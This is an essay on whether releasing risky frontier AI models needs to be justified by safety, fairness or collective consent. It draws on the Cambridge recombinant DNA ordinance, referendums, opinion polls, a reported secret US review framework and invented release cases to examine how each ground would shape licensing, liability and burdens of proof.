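Hypothetical consent asks what reasonable people would agree to under fair conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious patient, because they can't ask him. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason to distrust it in other cases. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know its value, and on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. The fact that you would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to buy it for $100 on Wednesday. If residents would accept a release because it is safe and benefits them, then those reasons justify it, and their hypothetical agreement adds little.

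A vote by representatives produces a decision that binds those who lost. But voters choose a legislator for her views on taxes and schools as well as AI, so her vote on AI may not match their views. A legislature may also fail to decide. Congress has passed none of the three main bills on frontier AI, and its inaction doesn't mean that Americans have agreed to whatever developers do in the meantime.

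A referendum puts a single question to everyone. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to switch on a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. About 50.5% voted no, and the reactor has never run. The vote was decisive, but it came after the country had paid for the plant, and the margin was so narrow that slightly different weather might have changed the result.

Citizens' panels consult fewer people but give them more time to consider the question. *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses* (Times Higher Education, 1994) reports that at the first British "consensus conference", in 1994, 16 lay people questioned experts about plant biotechnology and wrote a report that the organisers hoped would influence policy. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a more powerful panel for AI. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would train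 for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow, and a developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them.

A larger panel is more likely to include members of minorities. If 10% of the population belongs to some minority, a random panel of eight has a 43% chance of including none of its members. For a panel of a hundred, that chance is about 1 in 38,000. But a larger panel doesn't help if the developer can ignore its conclusions, and Frazier himself warns that companies may consult the public only for show.

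"Social licence" is a term from the mining industry for a community's continuing acceptance of a company's work. Nobody issues the licence, and a company usually learns that it has lost it from protests such as road blockades. A community can therefore withdraw its acceptance easily, but it is almost impossible to check whether a company has it, and the most organised people have the most influence. Companies have also tried asking their users directly, with little success. In 2012, Facebook let its users vote on policy changes, but the result was binding only if 30% of them voted, and fewer than 1% did.

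Every substitute for consent works less well once people depend on the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to control it well early on, and by the time the effects are clear, too many people have an interest in keeping it. If a developer has published a model's weights, even a unanimous vote to withdraw consent would not retrieve any of the copies people have already downloaded.

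### How Cambridge decided about recombinant DNA

Cambridge, Massachusetts, combined a citizens' panel with a vote by representatives. In 1976, a year after the Asilomar meeting, Harvard University planned to build a laboratory there for recombinant DNA experiments that required P3 containment, the second strictest of four levels. P3 laboratories had controlled access and air pressure low enough to keep air from leaking out.

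Harvard told the city very little about its planned recombinant DNA laboratory. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that the university announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local paper. The notice mentioned plans to "renovate" some space but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. Several of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a university committee review it. In June a local weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", which one of the mayor's secretaries noticed.

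The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had quarrelled with Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. The first of the public hearings he called opened with high school students singing "This Land Is Your Land". Vellucci enjoyed the spectacle, but he also sensibly asked why scientists should do this work in one of the most crowded cities in the country rather than in a stricter laboratory somewhere remote.

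At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 to ask the universities for a voluntary three-month "good faith" moratorium. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and MIT agreed. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, so work needing less containment continued. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wanted a much wider ban and complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides.

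The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He chose residents, among them a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two alternatives. If he appointed supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens, the first two groups would spend their time trying to win over the third. Scientists who knew the subject and hadn't already taken sides would be hard to find.

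None of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and ran their meetings like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They required proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city, a standard that, taken literally, no new kind of experiment could have met.

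In practice, they were more flexible. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH's rules, with some extra precautions. Its members considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside their task. But they insisted that scientists should not weigh the risks and benefits among themselves, and thought it had helped that nobody on the board worried about losing grants or talented colleagues. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that its rules for P3 experiments were strict enough for P4.

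The council had already extended the moratorium by three months. It now added 30 days, and on 7 February it passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. The main provisions were these:

- The NIH's rules bound everyone who did such experiments in the city.
- Nobody could do experiments that needed more than P3 containment and weakened bacteria, and P3 experiments had to use bacteria of that kind.
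- Each institution had to train its laboratory staff, try to detect bacteria escaping in its workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include technicians and an outside member whom the city approved.
- A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratory.

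The Cambridge ordinance added modest precautions to the NIH's rules, but it substantially changed who had authority. In *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* (1978), Berger describes the NIH's rules as the work of scientists regulating scientists. The ordinance covered private companies as well as researchers with NIH grants, and elected councillors could change it.

Vellucci had wanted a complete ban. When that failed, he voted for the ordinance and filed an affidavit recording his opposition to it, as Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Although he had lost, he accepted the collective decision as binding on him.

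Some scientists objected to the rules. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade work the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard's biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until the university finished its laboratory. Scheffler thinks the rules eventually helped the biotechnology industry, because companies preferred a city that had already debated the issue. In neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, 200 residents came to question the Genetics Institute, and the company gave up on the site. Cambridge surely gained more from being close to Harvard and MIT than from its ordinance, but the ordinance clearly didn't drive the industry away.

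The city's power to change its mind proved fragile. In 1978 the council repealed the ordinance by accident, and nobody seems to have noticed until 1980, when the company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. Biogen wanted rules, but objected to renewing its permit every year, because the city could then refuse renewal after the company had invested millions of dollars. The council agreed in 1981 to replace the yearly permit with a yearly inspection, and a year later a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink.

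Cambridge did well on knowledge, fairly well on withdrawal, and worst on who was included. Sullivan picked the board himself, and people in Somerville and Boston had no vote, though the city boundary would not have contained escaped bacteria. The head of Harvard's own biohazards committee had said that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". Ackermann made a similar point about the research itself, saying that if scientists couldn't do it in their laboratories, they would do it in their basements in Belmont, the next town.

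### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

No government has asked its citizens about frontier AI in a comparable way. The closest thing to a demand that one do so is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

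The second condition makes the statement unusual. If every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public still refused, the ban would stay in place. So the signatories are asking for consent as well as safety. They don't explain whose support would count or how to measure it. National referendums, a United Nations vote and opinion polls would all measure "buy-in" of a kind, and they could easily give different results.

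Polls suggest that the condition is far from met in the United States. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should either wait until it is proven safe and controllable or never be developed, while 5% favoured developing it as fast as possible. The result is less striking than it sounds, because few people would choose to build something before it is safe, and the question didn't mention what they might lose by waiting.

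Gallup asked a better question that spring. It had more than 3,000 American adults choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" and developing AI quickly with fewer rules, and 80% chose to keep the rules. Pew Research Center asked roughly 5,000 adults in June 2025 how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

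These results are evidence of what Americans would accept, but answering a pollster isn't consenting. The respondents had no briefing and no reason to think their answers would decide anything. Gallup's question also doesn't specify how much slower development would be, or what people would lose as a result. Someone who favours rules in general might oppose one that delayed a treatment for her own illness.

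On 3 November 2026, Americans cast binding votes on a related issue, whether to restrict data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

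Frazier counts the opposition to data centres as a sign that AI companies are losing their social licence, but the votes were about building sites, not about whether AI is too dangerous. A town that turns away a data centre may be happy to use models that run somewhere else, and Harwood's voters were not agreeing to the risks of whatever a company trains there. The measures show that ordinary local government can put a question about AI companies to a binding vote at short notice.

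### Power over people who cannot leave

Votes and polls matter here only if developers need the public's approval in the first place. One argument that they do starts from the power developers have:

1. Nobody may exercise serious power over people who can't escape it unless those people have authorised it.
2. A developer that releases a technology that could kill people exercises such power over them.
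3. Knowledge and good intentions don't amount to authorisation.
4. The developer therefore needs approval through a procedure in which those people have a say.

Abiri (2026) defends the third premise in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page constitution for its model Claude. Abiri calls it the most sophisticated document of its kind and doesn't question its authors' seriousness or openness. But Abiri argues that publishing a decision doesn't mean the public made it, and that the people who will live with Claude's values didn't choose them.

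Abiri adds that Anthropic knows how to consult the public. In 2023 it helped run an experiment in which about a thousand Americans, a roughly representative sample, contributed principles for a model. The resulting constitution overlapped by only about 50% with Anthropic's own, and a model trained on it showed less bias on nine measures while performing just as well on other tasks. The 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. Abiri's complaint is fair, although a thousand Americans could not have authorised anything for the many other countries where people use Claude.

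The first two premises are harder to defend. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine a similar argument about who should choose an AI system's values. They think its supporters have to show that an AI's values can coerce people, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts couldn't avoid the coercion another way. They find problems with all four claims.

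Their main doubt is whether users are coerced. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its user can switch to another assistant or go to a shop, so she is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. Competition between differently designed systems might therefore remove the problem without any vote. This reply works for disagreements about an assistant's values but fails for catastrophic risks. A resident of the city in the release case can't switch to a developer that won't endanger her, because she isn't a customer, and a second developer would only add to the danger.

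Calling the release coercion is still odd, since in almost every outcome the residents remain free to do everything they did before. "Power" is a better word, but using it may make the argument cover too much. The inventors of the car and the internet changed everyone's lives, often for the worse, and nobody voted on either invention. Berger records that biologists in the 1970s claimed a right to free inquiry and feared that public control would stifle it. The first premise therefore has to be limited to power that is serious and inescapable, which includes a chance of killing a million people but excludes most inventions and nearly all research.

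Steingrüber and Baum also ask what justifies the procedure itself. Any vote needs rules about who may take part and what counts as winning, and people can reasonably disagree about those rules. If they vote on the rules, they need further rules for that vote. Every existing government has this problem, so a developer that rejects a legislature's authority because of it would still need to explain why its own authority is better justified.

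Finally, Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too vague to govern anything. Cambridge avoided this by asking a narrow question about one kind of laboratory. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, which is roughly what the city had.

### An uninformed majority

There is a mathematical case for trusting the public's judgment, despite the common objection that the public doesn't understand the technology. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, concerns a vote between a right and a wrong answer. If voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

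The theorem can also count against majority voting. If each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, which voters who watch the same news don't do. And as Steingrüber and Baum point out, the theorem applies to experts too. A panel of 101 experts who are each right 60% of the time does as well as the 10,001 voters.

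Experts should probably estimate the risk, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much of it other people should bear. They may also have something to gain from the technology. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argued in 1977 that scientists whose careers depended on recombinant DNA had different things to gain and lose than most working people did. The same is true of an engineer who owns shares in an AI company.

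The Cambridge board's experience suggests that lay people can learn enough to make such a decision, at least if they have four months and no stake in the result. It is weaker evidence about how millions of busy voters would do. Panels can also miss dangers. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks the debate overlooked the danger of deliberate misuse of DNA. The scientists at Asilomar had also left biological weapons off their agenda, so more expertise would not necessarily have helped.

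### People without a vote

When a release could harm anyone in the world, a vote by one country also leaves out most of the people at risk. If every American voted, about 96% of those in danger would still have no say. Austria faced this problem in 2000, when the Czech Republic started a reactor at Temelín, near the border, after Austrians had voted against their own. Austrians protested and blocked border crossings. They obtained an agreement on safety measures and information, but no veto.

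Giving every country a veto over every release would recreate Hansson's dilemma with nearly 200 voters instead of a million. Many of those governments would vote without asking their own citizens. The Espoo Convention of 1991 already applies a weaker rule to large industrial projects. A country planning one that is likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border has to inform its neighbours and let their public comment. A similar duty for frontier AI would let people abroad comment on a release but not refuse it. For risks to the whole world, only a treaty would come closer to consent, and its legitimacy would depend on how many people the signing governments actually represented.

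People who don't exist yet can't comment. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) calls the debate about whether future generations would consent to genetic changes "mired in philosophical confusion" and concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. That seems right for AI too. Present voters can protect future people's interests, as parents do for a baby, but shouldn't claim that those people agree. They can also avoid decisions that later voters couldn't reverse, which would leave those voters at least some choices.

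### Majorities that accept a risk for someone else

Majorities may also approve a risk that falls on other people. Suppose, in the release case, that the release is worth $100 to everybody, but the danger leaves each resident of one city $900 worse off on balance. If the city is American, it has about 0.3% of the country's population, so its residents would lose a national vote overwhelmingly to people who face no danger. Vellucci understood this. When the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health defended the laboratory at the Cambridge hearings, Vellucci asked how he would feel if it were in Brookline, where the dean lived. The dean conceded that he would sympathise with the mayor.

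Governments have taken two approaches to local consent for nuclear waste sites. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for the country's most dangerous waste. The law let the state object, and its governor did in 2002, but Congress overrode him within months. Nevada kept fighting, and the site has still not opened. Finland instead gives the local council an absolute veto. The council of Eurajoki, a municipality that already had reactors and the tax revenue they bring, agreed in 2000 to take the country's waste.

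A local veto works for waste because the government can try another town. In the release case, the city could protect itself only by stopping the release for everyone, which would cost the rest of the world almost $800 billion. A sum that large leaves plenty of money to compensate residents. Paying each resident $1,000 for the risk would leave each of them $100 better off. The developer could make that offer and let the city vote. Some residents might still be outvoted, but only by people who faced the same danger.

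## Cases in which safety, fairness and consent disagree

A release can satisfy safety, fairness and consent together if it passes a test of acceptable risk, the developer pays the residents of the endangered city enough, and they vote to accept. Nobody then has to decide which of the three grounds matters most. Four invented cases show what happens when the grounds conflict. In each, the country has 100 million people, an accident would kill a million of them, and analysts value a life at $10 million.

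### A safe release that voters reject

A developer's new model would be worth $100 to each person in the country. The chance of an accident is 1 in 10 million, and the expected number of deaths is 0.1. Each person's risk of death is 1 in a billion, which is equivalent to losing one cent. After a long campaign, 70% of voters reject the release, many because they distrust the company, but the developer releases the model anyway.

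There is no safety reason to stop the release, because a ban would give up $10 billion of benefits to avoid $1 million of expected harm. The release isn't unfair either, since everyone runs the same tiny risk and has an expected net gain of $99.99.

Only collective consent counts against the developer. Imposing a 1 in a billion chance of death is hardly serious power over anyone, so the voters' best complaint is that they had settled a question they had a right to settle, and a company overruled them because it thought they were wrong. That right has limits, since a majority can't rightly close a newspaper, and a developer might claim a similar freedom to offer something harmless. The claim is more convincing for publishing research than for selling a product, which governments routinely regulate for reasons other than danger.

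### A dangerous release that voters approve

Another model has a 1 in 50 chance of causing the accident, which could kill anyone in the country. The expected deaths are 20,000, and each person's risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the highest yearly risk that British regulators would tolerate for a member of the public. At the analysts' prices, the risk costs each person $2,000 and the benefits are worth $500. After months of public hearings, 60% vote for the release.

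The release clearly fails on safety, but its supporters could reply that the analysts have the prices wrong. Analysts base those prices partly on the risks people choose to accept, so an informed vote in favour is evidence that the benefits are worth more than $500 or that the danger costs less than $2,000. But the vote is evidence only about the people who voted yes. If each of them gains $500 on balance and everyone else loses $1,500, the country still loses $30 billion.

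The release is also unfair to its opponents, who each lose more from it than anyone would lose from a ban. Children have the strongest complaint, because they have the most years of life to lose and cannot vote.

Someone who cared only about collective consent would have to accept the result of the vote. But a majority can authorise only what it has a right to decide, and many constitutions deny majorities the power to override individual rights. A climber may accept a 1 in 5,000 chance of death for herself, but it is much less clear that 60 million people may accept that risk for the other 40 million.

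### A danger that falls on a poor region

Suppose the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, as in the release case, but all the victims would live in one poor region of a million people. Few people there can afford the product, so it is worth $20 to each resident of the region and $100 to everyone else. The benefits total $9.92 billion and the expected harm is $1 billion.

The release is acceptable on safety grounds with reasonable precautions, because the benefits far exceed the expected harm and each resident's risk is at the British ceiling, not above it. But it is plainly unfair, because each resident is $980 worse off on balance, while a ban would cost anyone else only $100. As with the endangered city, the rest of the country could afford to compensate the residents. Paying each resident $1,000 would cost everyone else about $10 each and leave everyone better off.

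Whether the release has collective consent depends on who votes. The country would probably approve it and the region would probably refuse.

Poor residents who badly need money might accept the risk for $300, so the developer could offer $400 and win the region's vote. Each resident would be better off by her own judgment, and the region would have consented. Someone who cares about fairness could still object that the residents accept so little only because they are poor. But forbidding the deal would leave them just as poor, so it would be better to require the developer to pay the full $1,000.

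The safety calculation can make this worse if analysts price lives by what people would accept. The poor region would then look like the best place for the danger, because the expected harm there would be only $300 million. In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then the World Bank's chief economist, signed a memo arguing that by this logic rich countries should send toxic waste to poor ones. He later said he hadn't meant it seriously. American agencies generally avoid the problem by using the same value for everyone's life.

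### A secret approval that happens to be right

In the last case, an official examines a model in secret and clears it. The actual risk is only 1 in 10 million, and the model harms nobody.

An open procedure could not have made the public any safer in the case of this one release. But officials approve many models, and a safety argument also has to account for their mistakes. If an official's approvals are correct 95% of the time, the chance that 20 in a row are all correct is 36%. If she published her reasoning and outsiders caught half of her mistakes before release, that chance would rise to 60%.

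In the closest real counterpart, the American government in 2026 held back some frontier models and cleared others without publishing its standards. The administration disputes that description. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. Two people familiar with the matter told the network that the administration was choosing which organisations could use the newest models.

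De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that it is reasonable for governments to review models before release, but objects to the procedure. About 100 organisations had early access to models, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations. The administration had also reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

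The invented official is right by assumption, but outsiders can't tell whether the real officials were right. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the public therefore gets no assurance from a secret review, even a sound one. People worried about safety can't check the tests, and a company that fails can't rule out a political motive. Semafor suggests a less sinister explanation for the secrecy, that the government doesn't yet have much of a method to hide.

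A published test could help an attacker, which is a good reason to keep some of the details secret. Londoño grants this, and De Mooy points out that export controls have long dealt with the same problem. For decades, the government published the encryption strength that would trigger a review but kept its assessment methods classified.

The secrecy is also unfair to some developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. The administration has a better claim to public consent than any developer, because voters elected the president. But voters can't judge him on rules they haven't seen, and the Center for American Progress stresses that Congress never explicitly gave him this power.

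| Case | Safety | Fairness | Collective consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe release that voters reject | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Dangerous release that voters approve | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, above all to children | Acceptable, if the majority had the right to decide |
| Danger to a poor region | Acceptable, with reasonable precautions | Unacceptable without compensation | Depends on who votes |
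| Correct approval in secret | Acceptable this time, but a bad general practice | Acceptable, unless some developers get favours | Unacceptable |

### What each ground changes in the law

Two legislators can both vote for a licence and want different laws, because the ground affects how a norm should work.

| Norm | On the ground of safety | On the ground of fairness | On the ground of collective consent |
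|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the delay causes | Officials must check who bears the risk and who gains | Elected representatives must create the power, and the public must have a say in its use |
| Duty of care and liability | Makes carelessness expensive, if the developer can pay | Moves the loss from the victim to whoever imposed the risk | Does little, because courts act after the developer has decided |
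| Precautionary rule | Buys time to learn about the danger | Protects people who would bear a one-sided risk | Keeps the choice open until people can make it |
| Published rules and audits | Help outsiders find mistakes | Show who is in danger | Inform the public but don't ask it |

The burden of proof is one difference. On the ground of safety, it should depend on which mistake is worse. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost *L*, that blocking a safe one would cost *B*, and that the model has a probability *p* of being dangerous. Releasing it is worthwhile when *pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when

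*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If releasing an unsafe model is as bad as withholding a safe one, the developer only has to show that its model is more likely safe than not, which is the usual standard of proof in civil courts. If releasing an unsafe model is 99 times worse, the developer has to show a 99% probability of safety. If the justification is fairness, whoever wants to impose a one-sided risk has to justify it to the people exposed. If the justification is collective consent, the developer has to prove that it has permission, and safety data can't replace that permission, just as a police officer who needed a warrant can't justify a search by what she found.

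A review deadline can implicitly shift the burden of proof from the developer to the government. De Mooy would let a developer release its model when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law has a similar deadline, so a regulator would in effect approve any model it did not review in time. Such deadlines make sense only if delay is usually worse than a mistaken release.

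Whether the people affected can waive a rule also depends on what justifies it. If the rule is justified by safety, a regulator has little reason to let them waive it, except that their willingness is some evidence of what the benefits are worth. If it is justified by fairness, a person can give up her own protection, provided she had a real alternative. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had made a patient sign away his right to sue for negligence before it would admit him. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the waiver, partly because he was in no position to bargain. If the rule is justified by collective consent, the group can waive it by the same procedure that made it, but one member can't waive it for the others.

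Whether payment cures a breach depends on the kind of right the rule protects. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished rights that nobody may take without the owner's agreement from rights that others may take if they pay a price set by a court. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours sued a cement plant over dirt and vibration. New York's highest court let the plant keep operating if it paid them $185,000 in permanent damages, because closing it would have wasted an investment of over $45 million. A dissenting judge objected that the court was licensing a continuing wrong.

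The majority's answer suits the safety justification. For safety, the payment matters mainly because it makes the developer weigh the harm, so it could even go to the government instead of the victims. Fairness requires that the money reach the people who bear the risk, and money can't make up for a death. Under collective consent, the neighbours had a right to refuse the money.

Londoño asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable after the government had cleared its model. American law on this varies by product. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state injury claims, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that approval of a drug's label did not block a claim over its warnings. A lawmaker concerned only with safety might protect approved developers from lawsuits if regulators judged better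 than juries, but one concerned with fairness wouldn't, because the victim loses just as much whether or not an official approved the product.

A developer with a perfect safety record might ask for an exemption from a norm. If the norm is justified by safety, the request is reasonable in principle, but no AI developer will have enough releases for its record to prove much about rare disasters. If the norm is justified by fairness, a good record reduces what the developer owes people for the risk but doesn't show that those people share in the gains. If the norm is justified by collective consent, the record is irrelevant, just as someone who has driven safely for 30 years without a licence has still broken the law.

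Finally, who may set the standard depends on the ground that justifies it. If only safety matters, whoever judges danger most accurately should set it, probably technical experts independent of the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would work with the companies it was assessing to decide how to measure several dangers, and couldn't block a release. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. Anthropic's version looks safer, but if the standard requires collective consent, neither company may choose its own regulator. Fairness also requires that people who would profit from a lax standard not set it, and that those most at risk be able to challenge it.

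### Whether safety is the basic ground

On one view, fairness and consent matter because they make people safer. A developer takes more care if it has to compensate the people it harms, and it can't easily hide a danger if it needs voters' approval.

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Fairness versus Welfare*, make the best argument for a broader version of this view. They would judge legal rules only by their effects on people's welfare, including their safety and everything else that makes their lives go better. They argue that giving independent weight to fairness tends to make people worse off, sometimes everyone. Suppose that everyone drives carefully and the same amount, and that each person causes and suffers an average of $100 of harm a year. It would be fair to make drivers compensate their victims, but this would leave those averages unchanged. If the rule made nobody more careful and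 cost $20 a head in legal fees, everyone would be $20 worse off.

The example works because everyone is in the same position. Fletcher's principle of fairness wouldn't require compensation there either, since the drivers put one another at risk. A developer and a poor region are not in the same position. Kaplow and Shavell also exempt concern about income distribution from their argument, so they could support helping the region through taxes and public spending, though this wouldn't help residents killed in the accident.

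The best objection to this view is that it misdescribes the complaint in the cases of the ignored vote and the secret approval. If the developer really knows better than the voters, and ignoring them does no further damage, on this view it has done nothing wrong. Any company confident in its own estimates could use this reasoning.

A defender can answer with Steingrüber and Baum's distinction between arguing that democracy usually makes people better off and arguing that it does so in a particular case. Requiring votes and open procedures every time is the safest policy if they usually prevent harm and nobody can reliably pick out the exceptions beforehand. That explains why an official shouldn't approve models in secret even when she is right, but not why the voters would still have a complaint if the exceptions were easy to recognise.

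### Whether a developer must satisfy all three

On another view, safety, fairness and consent are separate conditions, and a release must meet all of them. Medical research works roughly this way. For 40 years, American government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, deceived hundreds of Black men with syphilis and left them untreated. Congress responded by setting up a commission, whose Belmont Report (1979) requires researchers to keep risks reasonable in relation to the benefits, select their subjects fairly and obtain informed consent. A trial is therefore unethical if its subjects never agreed to it, even if it is very safe, or if it puts volunteers in danger for no purpose.

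This view explains the four cases most naturally. The voters, the children, the poor region and the public that didn't know about the approval all seem to have a real complaint, and resolving one complaint doesn't resolve the others.

One worry is that requiring safety, fairness and consent together would amount to a ban. If 80% of releases met each condition, and the conditions were independent, about 51% would meet all three. If only half met each, about 13% would meet all three. If consent meant that every resident had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, however safe and fair it was.

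The worry is justified if safety means no risk at all, fairness means exactly equal shares or consent means unanimous agreement. More moderate versions of these conditions are often compatible. In the poor region, the developer could take reasonable precautions, pay each resident $1,000 and let the region vote. Meeting one condition can also make another easier to meet, because people are more likely to vote for a safer release and a better offer. Cambridge resumed its DNA research after about seven months, with extra precautions and a unanimous council vote.

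Requiring consent would mean that any release that endangered the whole world had to wait for a treaty. That would be absurd for a 1 in a billion risk to each person, so the requirement should apply only to sufficiently serious risks. A ban can also be dangerous, unfair to the sick and unpopular. If bans had to meet the same conditions, sometimes neither the release nor the ban would pass. Defenders of the conditions could reply that the developer must justify its action because it creates the danger, but that is harder to defend to a patient who will die without the technology.

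Someone unsure which ground is right could weigh them instead. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which multiplies the value of an act under each moral theory by the probability that the theory is correct, then adds the results. Suppose the safe release is worth +10 if consent doesn't matter and −30 if it does, and someone gives consent a 20% chance of mattering. The release is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it may go ahead. If ignoring the voters counted as −50, the total would be −2 and the release would not go ahead. The rule avoids giving safety, fairness and consent a veto each, but it needs a common scale for lives saved and votes ignored, and it is hard to see where that scale would come from.

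### Agreement without a shared ground

Perhaps lawmakers don't have to settle any of this. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a result and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on the deeper principle. One of his examples is strict liability, which some people support because it is efficient, some because of how it distributes losses and some because it protects rights.

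He also describes how the US Sentencing Commission wrote its guidelines for judges. Some people wanted it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its seven members ranked them differently. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but no evidence was precise enough to set them. The commission instead based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

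Sunstein's best argument is that people who disagree deeply still have to live together and make decisions in limited time. People who lose a decision under such an agreement may win the next one, and nobody has declared their whole outlook mistaken. The law can also change as people learn more, which matters for a technology as new as frontier AI.

The campaign to publish the White House framework looks like an agreement of this kind. Stan describes a coalition of left and right behind it. Its supporters can have different reasons for wanting the text published. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, worries about cronyism and the burden on innovation, while the liberal Center for American Progress fears a president who punishes his enemies.

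In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas propose such agreements on AI policy between people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about future catastrophes. They warn that these agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out their limits. Publishing the framework would test this agreement, because the Center wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict dangerous models, while Londoño fears a testing regime as prescriptive as licensing.

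Stix and Maas also warn that a quick agreement may end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy, and that people may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible" development, that settles nothing. People with quite different fears could sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, because the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* lists economic disempowerment, lost civil liberties, national security and human extinction among the concerns. But the signatories left "strong public buy-in" undefined, which is an example of the vagueness Stix and Maas warn about.

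Sunstein accepts that agreement doesn't make a rule good. He also designed the idea mainly for judges, and thinks legislators can legitimately argue about first principles. He notes that Congress has often been able to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing on words such as "feasible", "reasonable" or "a margin of safety" and leaving others to define them. Senators did much the same in September 2026, when they discussed making AI developers take "reasonable" steps against catastrophe. If such a law passed, a developer would eventually argue that it had acted reasonably because total benefits exceeded total harm, and people in a poor region would reply that they had received almost none of the benefits. The regulator would then have to choose between justifications that the senators had avoided discussing.
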